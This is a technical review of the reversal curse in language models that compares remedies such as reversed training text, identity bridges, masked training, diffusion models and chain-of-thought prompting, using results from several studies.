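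Golovneva and colleagues point out that the phrases the assistant model produces can be odd, such as "of developing the first emotional", and depend on the model and prompt. They also doubt that the method would work on long pretraining documents, since Guo and colleagues tried it only on short sentences.

### Having a model write the reversal

Reversed and shuffled sentences are not English, but a model could write the converse of a fact in ordinary English, such as "'A Journey Through Time' was directed by Daphne Barrington", to add to the training data. Models can do this because they easily reverse a fact that is stated in their context.

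*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) presented an early version of the idea, in which a model generates the implications of its training statements and then trains on them. This substantially improved accuracy on Berglund and colleagues' reversal tests, though the paper describes the problem as far from solved.

Lampinen and colleagues generated new text in two ways. In the local method, they gave the model one sentence at a time and prompted it for rephrasings and inferences. The prompt included worked examples, in one of which "trillips are taller than zax" becomes "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global method, they put the entire training set into the prompt, followed by one document from it, and prompted the model for all the consequences of that document in light of the others. They then finetuned the model on the original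 and generated text together.

Finetuning on the augmented data raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on reverse questions about the invented celebrities from near zero to about the level it had reached with the dataset in its prompt. Augmentation also helped with the comparisons between nonsense words, and on the hierarchy of 110 categories it often did better than putting the data in the prompt. But questions about categories that the training data mentioned only once remained hard.

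When a document states a fact in several ways, the augmented data works better if each sentence becomes a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model learns little from a sentence that the preceding text already makes predictable. If "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" comes just before the reversed statement, the model can copy her name from the context without learning to recall it from the film's title.

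The high score on the celebrities doesn't show that the model learned to reverse facts. The local prompt includes an instruction to write reversals, so the generated text probably contains the tested statements almost word for word. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), two of whom worked on the original method, make this criticism in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two similar sets of facts and augmented only the first. Augmentation helped with reversals in the first set, including those that the model couldn't have worked out another way. In the second set, it made no measurable difference compared with ordinary finetuning.

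Adding the converses to the training data works well if a developer only wants the model to know them. But the reversing happens before training, and the finetuned model is no better at reversing relations than it was before.

### Training on "The name of Alice is Alice"

All these methods include the reverse of each tested fact in the training data in some form. Ma and colleagues tried to avoid this by adding statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge.

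Their theory concerns a one-layer transformer that pays equal attention to an entity s and a relation r. Its logits are

½W(z_s + z_r)

where z_s and z_r are fixed vectors and W is the product of two trained matrices. The margin of an answer is its logit minus that of a wrong answer, so the model is right when every margin is positive. Many different matrices W would fit the training facts. With enough training in small steps, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm that still gives every training answer a margin of at least 1. (The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It is low when the entries are small and the columns resemble each other.)

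Four numbers are enough to show the main idea. Each measures how much an input favours one entity over others of the same kind.

| | Given Barrington | Given the film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barrington over other directors | f | g |
| The film over other films | l | m |

The trained fact requires l to be at least 1. The reverse question depends on g. For a two-by-two matrix like this, the nuclear norm is

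√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

With forward facts only, the lowest possible value is 1, reached when l is 1 and the other three are zero. A nonzero g would raise it to 1 + |g|, so g stays at zero and the film's title gives every director the same logit. Ma and colleagues prove this for the full model, where the right director's margin over any other is exactly zero.

The identity statements also require f and m to be at least 1. If f, l and m are all 1, the norm is √5 (about 2.24) when g is 0 and 2 when g is 1. Learning the reverse link now makes the matrix simpler, because its two columns become identical. The full proof also accounts for the relations and shows that the reverse answer gets a positive margin over every other entity.

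The film's title picks out two candidates, Barrington among the directors and itself among the films, and the relation must determine which is the answer. Training on "directed" makes the model favour films. The proof assumes that the vector for "was directed by" is exactly the negative of the one for "directed", so "was directed by" makes the model favour directors, even though it never appears in training. Without some such assumption, nothing would make the model favour Barrington over the title it was just given.

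Ma and colleagues defend this by analogy with the finding that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". If relations are directions, inverse relations could be opposite directions. This is a big simplification, because "husband" and "wife" occur in similar contexts, so a real model probably gives them fairly similar vectors rather than opposite ones. The theory also assumes the relation is one-to-one.

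### The identity bridge in a real model

In a real model, the simple version failed. Ma and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 couples, whose names they had paired at random. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" to the forward facts did nothing for reverse questions. What worked was a roundabout version:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
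- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model then completed "The wife of Bob is" with the right name in nearly 50% of cases. It did about as well on 100 pairs of parents and children. After training on the forward facts alone, it scored zero. The abstract of Ma and colleagues' conference version reports a success rate of 40%.

The reasoning behind this version is that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name. The model learns that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice, and it may then extend this to "Bob".

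None of the training statements gives the answer directly, because Bob's name never comes before Alice's. But the second statement trains the model to give Alice's name in answer to a question about a wife. This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model must be trained to predict the source, but suggests that it need not predict the source from the target's name.

The second statement also has an easier solution: copying the name already there. A model that learns this will say that the wife of Bob is Bob. With the simple version, the model ended up doing this about 60% of the time. The roundabout version made the error less common but did not eliminate it.

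The method is fragile in other ways. When Ma and colleagues used single-token numbers as names, accuracy was nearly 100%, but with three-token names it was 10%. "Daphne Barrington" is probably at least three tokens long. Accuracy also depended on weight decay. It was 12% at a setting of 0.15 and 55% at 0.30.

### Cost and side effects

| Remedy | Extra training text | Extra preparation |
| --- | --- | --- |
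| Random-segment reversal | as much again | almost none |
| Entity-preserving reversal | as much again | an entity detector reads all the text |
| Semantic-aware permutation | none | a language model divides every sentence |
| Augmentation by inference | new statements for every document | a language model writes them, sometimes with the whole dataset in its prompt |
| Identity bridge | seven short statements per pair | someone writes a template for each relation and its inverse |

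Adding "The wife of Bob is Alice" to the training data takes one statement, whereas the identity bridge takes seven, and should work far more than half the time. The identity bridge is more interesting as evidence that gradient descent can learn a reverse link that is absent from the training data.

All of these methods could also teach a model things that are false. "A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington" is nonsense as ordinary English, and "John loves Mary" may be untrue even if Mary loves John. Golovneva and colleagues argue that a model can easily tell reversed text from normal text, but in their entity-preserving version, the full stop at the beginning may be the only clue in sentences as short as these. *RECALL* gives the example of a model that reads "a bottle kicks Mary" and can then complete "a bottle is kicked by". The false sentence helps because the model links the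 two nouns and mostly ignores the verb, which is worrying if the verb matters. Neither Golovneva and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested whether their models came to accept false reversed statements. Coda-Forno and colleagues also warn that reversed data may distort the statistics of the language.

When a model writes the converses, they are usually true, but the mistakes are harder to spot. For example, it might turn "Most directors are film graduates" into "Most film graduates are directors", which doesn't follow but is fluent and has no tag to set it apart. According to *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, even "night and day" and "day and night" mean different things. The identity bridge has a problem with relations that aren't one-to-one. For example, "The child of Alice's mother is Alice" is misleading if Alice has a brother.

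How much these changes matter depends on whether the developer knows which questions people will ask. A shop that finetunes a model on its catalogue can guess that customers will describe a product and want its name, so it can add a sentence that goes from description to name for every item. In pretraining, developers can't predict the questions this way. Golovneva and colleagues note that most common facts probably already appear on the web in both orders, while many others appear only once. Those rare facts need reversing, but they are hard to pick out, so the safe choice is to reverse everything, which doubles the number of training tokens.

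## Changing which tokens the model learns to predict

A developer can leave the text in its original order and change which tokens the model predicts and from what context. In *The Factorization Curse* (2024), Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues argue that this choice causes the reversal curse.

### The factorisation curse

A text of D tokens has D! factorisations, one for each order in which a model could predict the tokens. That makes 6 for three tokens and about 3.6 million for ten. If a model's predictions were consistent, every order would give the text the same probability. A model has the factorisation curse if, for some order σ other than the order σ₀ that it trained on,

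∏ₜ p(x_σ(t) | x_σ(<t)) ≠ ∏ₜ p(x_σ₀(t) | x_σ₀(<t))

Here x_σ(t) is the token at step t of the order σ, and x_σ(<t) is all the tokens at earlier steps. A model can fit the joint distribution perfectly in one order and badly in another. Taken literally, the definition covers every real model, because the two products will never match exactly. The size of the difference is therefore what matters.

The definition covers more than reversed pairs. Suppose a model learns a list of footballers, with each name followed by the player's position, nationality and record. If a user asks for a goalkeeper from a certain country, the model must predict the name from the position and nationality, which no training example required it to do.

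The obvious remedy is to average the loss over all orders. This is impossible to do exactly for a text of any length, but a model can sample from the orders by uniform-rate masking. For each text, the training program draws a masking rate between 0 and 1, hides that share of the tokens at random, and has the model predict them from the visible ones. Kitouni and colleagues show that this gives the same loss on average. For a pair of tokens A and B it is

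−½ [log p(A) + log p(B)] − ½ [log p(A|B) + log p(B|A)]

Unlike the loss for next-token prediction, this one contains p(A|B), which the model needs to get from the film to Daphne Barrington.

BERT also learns by filling in hidden tokens, but at a fixed rate, usually 15%. Kitouni and colleagues compared the objectives on invented pairs of two-token names and on biographies of 10,000 invented people:

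| Training | Pairs, direct | Pairs, reverse | Birth date from name | Name from birth date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token, with token-reversed copies | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed-rate masking | 21% | 22% | 8% | 8% |
| Uniform-rate masking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

The 68% is notable because none of Golovneva and colleagues' reversed texts helped when a question gave only a birth date. At high masking rates, the birth date is sometimes almost the only text left visible, so the model practises predicting the name from it.

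A model could pass the test on pairs by assuming that every relation is symmetric. To check for this, Kitouni and colleagues trained models on chains of three entities, A → B → C, and asked what comes before B and what comes after it. Models trained with uniform-rate masking answered every question correctly. Models trained on text with the entities reversed, but with the reversal unmarked, gave the wrong neighbour 44% of the time. Adding a marker around the reversed text removed these errors, which supports Golovneva and colleagues' view that models can keep forward and reversed text apart if something distinguishes them.

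### WikiReversal

To test the objectives on ordinary prose, Kitouni and colleagues built WikiReversal from Wikipedia passages with labelled entities and relations. They kept facts whose first entity appears before the second in the passage, and wrote a direct and a reverse question for each. For example, one passage begins with the financier Agostino Magliani and later describes him as a native of Laurino. The direct question is "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" and the reverse question is "Who was born in Laurino?"

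The researchers trained the models on all the passages and 80% of the questions. In one version of the test, the training data included neither question about a test fact. In the other, they split the direct and reverse questions separately, so a model had usually been trained on the opposite question about the same fact. Mistral 7B was already pretrained, while the other models had about 100 million parameters and started from scratch.

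| Model | Neither question seen: direct | Neither question seen: reverse | Opposite question usually seen: direct | Opposite question usually seen: reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, next-token | 21% | 5.2% | 20% | 9.0% |
| Small, next-token | 14% | 4.3% | 28% | 6.2% |
| Small, fixed-rate masking | 3.4% | 2.7% | 29% | 10% |
| Small, uniform-rate masking | 11% | 7.9% | 66% | 46% |

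Mistral scored about 5% on reverse questions before finetuning, so the finetuning taught it almost nothing it could use in reverse. Uniform-rate masking did best on these questions, but still scored only 7.9%. The method is much better at reversing a short question and its answer than a fact in the middle of a passage.

Some of the questions are also poor. Kitouni and colleagues removed ambiguous ones by checking that each answer was unique within the dataset, but a question can still have other correct answers in the real world. The only answer marked correct for "Who holds the title of Grand Ayatollah?" is Mohammad Ali Araki, although the passage about him gives that title to someone else.

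### Filling in blanks with a decoder-only model

In an earlier experiment, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* compared next-token prediction with blank filling in the same pretrained model. Lv and colleagues used GLM, a family of models that can learn either way. In blank filling, the model reads the visible text with full attention and then writes the hidden span from left to right.

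Lv and colleagues also devised BICO, a method for training Llama, an ordinary decoder-only model, on a similar task. Llama was trained to attend only to earlier tokens, so removing the causal mask exposes it to unfamiliar relative positions, such as a token three places ahead. BICO treats that token as if it were three places behind. It hides 15% of the tokens, and the model predicts each one from the tokens on both sides. Half of the training steps use normal next-token prediction instead, because without them the model didn't learn when to stop writing.

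Both kinds of model trained on Berglund and colleagues' name-first celebrities:

| Model | Training | Direct questions | Reverse questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 2B | next-token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM 2B | blank filling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM 10B | next-token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM 10B | blank filling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 7B | next-token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 7B | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
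| Llama 13B | next-token | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 13B | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

BICO trains Llama with full attention, then restores the causal mask when the model answers questions. So the model doesn't need full attention to answer them.

The gains on less artificial tasks were small. After finetuning on maths problems, Llama 7B solved 6.5% of problems that ask for an unknown starting quantity, compared with 5.3% with next-token training. When the celebrities' descriptions came before their names in training, so the reverse task was to give the description, neither BICO nor blank filling scored above 1.7%. Lv and colleagues suggest that pretrained models associate a person with many possible descriptions and so don't favour one. The masking rate could also explain this result.

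### Masked diffusion models

BERT can fill in blanks, but it isn't much use for writing text. A masked diffusion model uses the same kind of training to produce a full text generator. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one called LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a masking rate t between 0 and 1.
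2. Hide each token of the text with probability t.
3. Predict all the hidden tokens at once, with full attention to the visible ones.
4. Add up −log p for the hidden tokens, divide by t, and adjust the weights to reduce the result.

Dividing the loss by t compensates for having fewer predictions at low masking rates. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) showed that a loss of this kind is a mixture of ordinary masked-training losses. Training with this loss is in effect the same as Kitouni and colleagues' uniform-rate masking.

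To generate an answer, LLaDA starts with the prompt and a row of masks, whose length the user sets. Suppose there are eight masks and four steps. The model predicts all eight tokens, keeps the two it is most confident about, and masks the other six again. It then predicts those six using the two it kept, and keeps two more at each step until no masks remain. Because the model chooses which tokens to keep by confidence, it may well fill in the last word of the answer first.

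Nie and colleagues tested reversal with 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. Without finetuning the model, they gave it one line and asked for the next or the previous one.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 51.8% | 45.6% |

LLaDA has a much smaller gap, and it recalls the previous line better than both decoder-only models. But its gap is smaller mainly because it recalls the next line less well. The three models were also trained on different data, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4o's training text quoted these poems out of order.

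Jeon and colleagues made a fairer comparison by finetuning five models on the same facts in one order only. These are the scores on reverse questions:

| Model | Type | Trained parent to child | Trained child to parent | T-REx (facts about entities) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA 8B | masked diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | masked diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | decoder-only | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
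| Qwen 2.5 7B | decoder-only | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | decoder-only | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The parents and children are real people, so Llama may have already learned some of the relationships. Qwen 3.5 can reason before it answers, but a 32-token limit allowed little reasoning. Jeon and colleagues suggest that Dream did worse than LLaDA on T-REx because it began as a decoder-only model and may have kept some of its left-to-right behavior. That wouldn't explain why Dream did slightly better than LLaDA on parents and children.

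### Why hiding tokens doesn't fully explain the improvement

Jeon and colleagues point out that the inclusion of p(A|B) in this training does not fully explain why it helps. Hiding the first name in "Alice's child is Bob" gives "[MASK]'s child is Bob", which teaches the model to predict Alice at the start of a sentence from Bob at the end. The reverse question, "Bob's parent is [MASK]", has Bob at the start and the answer, Alice, at the end. Nothing in the loss requires learning the first prediction to improve the second.

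They found a link in the network's design, which they analysed in a model with one layer. The logit for Alice at a hidden position i is

z(Alice) = Σₖ αᵢₖ Y(Alice, xₖ)

The attention weight αᵢₖ is how much position i attends to position k. Y(Alice, xₖ) is how strongly the token at position k supports Alice as the answer, and is computed from the product of three weight matrices. Most current models encode position by rotating the queries and keys (RoPE), so position affects the attention weights but not the values. Y(Alice, Bob) is therefore the same number wherever Bob appears.

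Suppose the vocabulary is Alice, Bob and Carol, every Y is zero, every probability is 0.33, and Bob gets half of the attention in both sentences. A gradient step of size 1 on "[MASK]'s child is Bob" raises Y(Alice, Bob), which is Bob's support for Alice, by 0.33 and lowers Bob's support for the other two names by 0.17 each. In "Bob's parent is [MASK]", half of that support reaches the hidden position. Counting only Bob's contribution, the probability of Alice rises from 0.33 to 0.39, although the model never trained on that sentence. Left-to-right training on the same fact would have left Bob's support for Alice at zero.

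This only works if the hidden position also attends to Bob in the reversed sentence. Jeon and colleagues prove that, with RoPE, the attention scores for the two orders should be positively correlated, with a correlation of at least 0.337 when the tokens are up to 50 positions apart. The proof assumes that queries and keys vary in a particular way, which they call an idealisation rather than a known property of real models. With ALiBi, which only adjusts each score according to distance, the correlation is exactly 1. With learned absolute positions, which the model adds to each token's vector before the first layer, the value vectors also change with position, so how strongly Bob supports predicting Alice depends on where Bob appears.

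The theory predicts that ALiBi will transfer best and absolute positions worst. Jeon and colleagues tested this with one-layer models on sequences containing a lowercase letter, its capital and some filler. The lowercase letter always came first in training, and the model had to recover it from the capital.

| Sequence length | Order | Absolute | RoPE | ALiBi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | as trained | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
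| 10 | reversed | 11.5% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| 20 | as trained | 97.8% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| 20 | reversed | 27.8% | 55.7% | 99.5% |

A one-layer decoder-only model scored 0% in the reversed order at every length. The predicted signs also appeared in LLaDA and Dream, where attention scores were correlated and training on one order pushed the weights in a similar direction to training on the other.

The theory cannot predict how accurate a model will be on reverse questions, because it gives only the direction of one small step for part of the weights, and other words in the prompt compete for attention and may support other answers. It also doesn't account for the meaning of the relation. In the one-layer model, "Bob" supports the answer "Alice" just as much in "Bob's child is [MASK]", where "Alice" is wrong, as in "Bob's parent is [MASK]". The letter task contains no relation, so a model can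 score perfectly by ignoring order, which would be a serious fault in ordinary language. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how a model learns inverse relations or avoids reversing too much, and that ALiBi's scores here don't make it a better choice in general.

### Masked finetuning

A decoder-only model can get much of the same benefit while keeping its causal mask. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) put a masked copy of each text in the context and trained the model to write out the original. The simplest training example is "[MASK] is B", then a separator, then "A is B". Only the text after the separator counts towards the loss.

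When the model has to predict A in the second copy, it has already seen B. A is hidden in the first copy, so the model can't copy it and has to learn it in its weights. The model learns little from predicting tokens that are visible in the first copy, because it can copy them. Each pass through the data hides different tokens, at rates between 5% and 95%. This is technically still next-token prediction with a different context.

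Pan and colleagues used 100 invented biographies, 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025, and the celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' study. The table gives scores on reverse questions, measured as the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. The first four rows are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Celebrities, name first | Celebrities, description first | Biographies | Wikipedia |
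| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Next-token, with paraphrases | 0.4% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 12.5% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 42.5% |
| Masked finetuning | 94.9% | 92.3% | 59.8% | 93.0% |
| LLaDA 8B, masked diffusion | 91.3% | 79.0% | 69.6% | 77.8% |

Masked finetuning also raised Llama's score on direct questions about the biographies from 12.1% to 97.1%. Results were similar for three other decoder-only models.

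The comparison with reversed text may be unfair. Golovneva and colleagues reported 89.7% for entity-preserving reversal on the name-first celebrities, far above the 12.5% here, so Pan and colleagues probably didn't get the best results that method can produce. They also report each model's highest score during training, which somewhat inflates the results for all the methods.

### The source has to be a prediction target

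Coda-Forno and colleagues compared masked finetuning with BERT-style masked training, then removed parts of each to find out what makes them work. Most facts in their training data appeared in both orders, to show that the relations were reversible, but the test facts appeared in only one order. Models trained on next-token prediction still scored close to zero on the missing reversals.

| Dataset | Masked training | Masked finetuning | Either method, source never hidden |
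| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple reversals (single-token entities) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the last column, the training program could hide the relation and the target but never the source. The model with full attention had access to both entities at every step but still answered none of the reverse questions correctly.

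The lower scores for masked finetuning could come from the model, the masking rate or the method. On simple reversals, where the researchers trained similar small models from scratch, the two methods did equally well. On the other two datasets, they used BERT-Large, an encoder with 340 million parameters, for masked training and Gemma 3, a decoder-only model with 4 billion, for masked finetuning. They masked 15% of tokens for BERT and 5% to 95% for Gemma. Pan and colleagues' much higher scores on the same celebrities suggest that masked finetuning can do better, though their scoring gives credit for part of a name.

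Coda-Forno and colleagues also varied which of the three tokens the program could hide on simple reversals. For masked finetuning, hiding the source at least some of the time was nearly enough. Masked training worked reliably only if both source and target were sometimes hidden, and it isn't clear why.

In a further test without reversal, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a model with full attention on facts of the form "A > B", hiding A and the relation but never B. When asked to complete "A >", in the same order as in training, the model scored 0%. It had used B as a clue at every step but had never had to produce it. The researchers call this a prediction bias. They note that developers often finetune chat models with a loss on the answers only, so a model may not learn to produce information that appears only in the questions.

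The models that could reverse facts had learned more than that two names go together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". Jeon and colleagues' theory allows for this error, but the models avoided it, perhaps because they had seen so many correct reversals of other facts. The theory also can't fully explain BERT's results, since BERT uses learned absolute positions, which transferred poorly in the one-layer experiment.

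Whether these models store a fact and its reverse as one fact or two is a separate question. In BERT, as in the decoder-only model, the vector for a fact was far from the vector for its reverse. With BERT, Coda-Forno and colleagues could also compare the vectors for the same fact with the answer hidden and with it visible, and these were much closer together. Their linear classifier couldn't tell reversals from unrelated facts in the decoder-only model, and in BERT it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same source.

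BERT therefore also seems to store two separate entries for each fact. It is less clear how the entries are organised. Distances between facts about the same source were smaller in the decoder-only model than in BERT, but the classifier results suggested that only BERT grouped facts by source.

### Masking rates and long names

Kitouni and colleagues conclude that ordinary training with full attention does not solve the problem, yet BERT scored 86.4% on the celebrities. The disagreement is mostly about generating answers rather than reversing facts. In Kitouni and colleagues' tests, models trained with fixed-rate masking did about equally badly on direct questions (21%) and reverse ones (22%). They say this masking reduces the reversal curse but fails when the answer is long.

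Length matters because the model only practises producing a whole name if all of it is hidden at once. If "Barrington" stays visible, the model can use it to guess "Daphne" and ignore the film. The chance of hiding the whole answer falls quickly at a fixed rate:

| Tokens in the answer | Fixed rate of 15% | Uniform rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 25% |
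| 20 | practically never | 4.8% |

With a uniform rate, the chance for an answer of k tokens is 1/(k + 1).

This accounts for most of the conflicting results. Coda-Forno and colleagues' simple reversals had one token per entity, so the problem did not arise, and models trained with masking scored 100%. Kitouni and colleagues' names each had two tokens that occurred in no other name, so either token was enough to predict the other, and training put little pressure on the model to learn anything else. Real-looking names fall in between. "Barrington" is only a partial clue to "Daphne", so a pretrained model can still learn to use the film to predict the name, and it can usually complete a name once it has the first part.

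It also suggests why Lv and colleagues' models couldn't produce descriptions. They tried BICO with masking rates of up to 55%, but at 45% the chance of hiding every token of a 20-token description is about one in nine million. Pan and colleagues tried rates of up to 95% and scored 92.3% on this kind of question. Their models had presumably learned the same expectations about names and descriptions in pretraining, which counts against Lv and colleagues' explanation.

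The model must therefore be trained to predict the whole source from a context that contains the target. Full attention alone is not sufficient, since BERT scores 0% if the source is never hidden. It is also unnecessary, because masked finetuning works with the causal mask in place.

### Costs in training and generation

Predicting tokens in every order is harder than predicting the next one. With uniform-rate masking, only half of the tokens are prediction targets on average, and many of those are nearly unpredictable because so little of the text is visible. On the biographies, Kitouni and colleagues' model kept improving on reverse questions long after it reached 100% on direct ones, and was still improving after 20,000 steps. On WikiReversal, it scored 11% on direct questions about facts it hadn't practised, compared with 14% for a model trained with next-token prediction.

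An earlier study by some of LLaDA's developers found that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as next-token prediction to reach the same likelihood. Nie and colleagues reply that the comparison isn't exact, because the diffusion loss gives only a bound on the likelihood. On six benchmarks, LLaDA roughly matched next-token models trained on the same data.

Diffusion models compare better with next-token models when data is scarce. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), next-token models learn almost as much from repeated text as from fresh text for about four passes, while diffusion models do so for up to 100. This is probably because each pass of diffusion training hides different tokens, which gives the model a new task. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, a diffusion model overtook a matched next-token model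 at programming after training on the same 10 billion tokens of Python about 150 times. Both results require a lot of extra computation, so they mainly matter to developers who have run out of text.

Generation also takes more computation, because full attention prevents LLaDA from reusing stored keys and values. Each step for a 1,000-token answer takes about a million comparisons per layer, so 100 steps take 100 million, about 200 times as many as a decoder-only model needs with a cache. At 100 steps, the diffusion model fills in ten tokens at a time, but using fewer steps tends to lower the quality. One compromise is to write the answer in blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block, so that finished blocks no longer change. *Efficient-DLM* (2025) describes how to convert pretrained decoder-only models into fast diffusion models with attention arranged in blocks.

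Masked finetuning adds no computation during generation, because the finished model is an ordinary decoder-only model with a cache. During training, each example is about twice as long as the original text. The extra length hardly matters for a few hundred new facts, but in pretraining it would require at least as much computation as adding a reversed copy of all the text.

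## How far chain-of-thought prompting removes the limits

A chain of thought can use the whole prompt, so it helps a lot with the Carmen problem, where the prompt contains all the information needed. It helps less with the question about Daphne Barrington, because the chain can only contain what the model recalls, and the model recalls facts in the direction it learned them.

### Restating the question

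If a model starts its reasoning on the Carmen problem with "Carmen needs 10 minutes for the crossword", it computes new vectors for this sentence, and every word in it can attend to the whole problem. A later sentence about the sudoku can then use the 10 minutes. In one way this is better than repeating the prompt, because a restatement can leave out the outdated figure.

Reasoning models often restate the question without being asked. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to detect restatements at the start of a model's reasoning. It found them in 71–86% of the solutions that three open reasoning models wrote for GSM8K problems. In a version of Llama 8B trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the restatements averaged about 219 tokens. That is much longer than a typical GSM8K question, so the detected passages probably include some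 reasoning too.

This model solved 63.8% of the problems when it restated the question and 57.2% when it didn't, but the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty. Hao and colleagues therefore also took wrong solutions, cut the reasoning off halfway, and had the model continue either directly or after the phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:".

| Model | Correct when continuing directly | Correct when continuing after the phrase |
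| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B Base, without reasoning training | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning training | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek's version of Llama 8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |

The phrase contains no information about the problem, so the improvement must come from what the reasoning models wrote after it. Hao and colleagues report that these models went back to the original quantities, whereas the direct continuations followed the mistaken reasoning. But the comparison doesn't show whether another interruption, such as "let me check that", would have worked as well. The researchers also didn't select problems with backward dependencies, so some of the benefit may come from rechecking the work.

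Training a model to restate questions had mixed results. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same worked solutions with and without an opening restatement. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.2% on GSM8K with the restatements and 90.8% without them. For the DeepSeek model, the restatements lowered the score from 80.5% to 78.2% under strict scoring and made almost no difference under more lenient scoring.

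Restating the question also can't replace the working. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that when a model's chain is erased and replaced with something else, such as filler or a copy of the question, the model can't do better than the best circuit of fixed depth, however it was trained. One of their tasks is like working out the final order of five cards after a long series of shuffles. Small transformers that wrote down the order after every shuffle solved this at every length tested, but did no better than chance when the researchers erased the chain. On competition maths problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

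For a problem like Carmen's, the model therefore needs both the restatement and the steps that follow, which together seem to remove most of the handicap. Thinking step by step reduced the drop in Gemini 3 Flash's score caused by a badly placed passage to about two points, and repeating the prompt adds little once a model reasons.

### Where a chain has nothing to start from

Restating the question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" only gives the model another copy of the title, and it never learned to recall the director from the title.

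Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six details, such as the birth date, university and employer. They then trained the models to answer reverse questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. Even when a question gave all six details and asked only for the first name, the models scored close to zero. It didn't help to include five differently worded biographies of each person, to repeat the full name in every sentence, or to use larger models and millions of people. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some of the details before the name.

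GPT-4 had similar trouble with real text. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time.

A chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on a different kind of question about the same invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100 university majors an arbitrary score from 0 to 99. The model had to give the remainder when the score of a person's major is divided by 5, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. After fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people, a model that answered directly scored 31.6% on new people. Another model was trained to write down the major first in half of the examples. It scored 99.3% when it did so in the test and 34.2% when it had to answer directly, so training on the intermediate step barely helped unless the model also wrote it out in the test.

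This works because the model learned from the biographies to recall a person's major from their name. Once the major is in the context, the model only has to find its score and work out the remainder. A reverse question gives the major and asks for the name, so it has no equivalent first step.

Word order in the training text matters even within a date. Models that could give someone's full date of birth often couldn't give the year alone, because the year came after the month and day in training. Writing out the whole date first solves this, since the model can start at the beginning of the sequence it learned.

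Allen-Zhu and Li also found a case where a chain of thought reached a reverse answer. When they gave GPT-4 a Bible verse and asked for the one before it, GPT-4 wrote the verse's number, such as 9:5, subtracted one to get 9:4, and recalled the text of that verse. This is possible because Bible verses appear online with their numbers both before and after them. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to other important documents for the same reason.

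### Forward routes to a reverse answer

In general, a chain can answer a reverse question if every step from the question to the answer is one that the model learned in the forward direction. There are at least three ways to do this:

| Route | Example | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An index | verse → its number → the number before → previous verse | labels that the model can recall from the text and the text from the labels |
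| Related facts | film → its lead actor → the director that actor usually worked with | other facts that connect the film to the director |
| Candidate checking | possible directors → the films of each → the one that matches | a shortlist that includes the right director |

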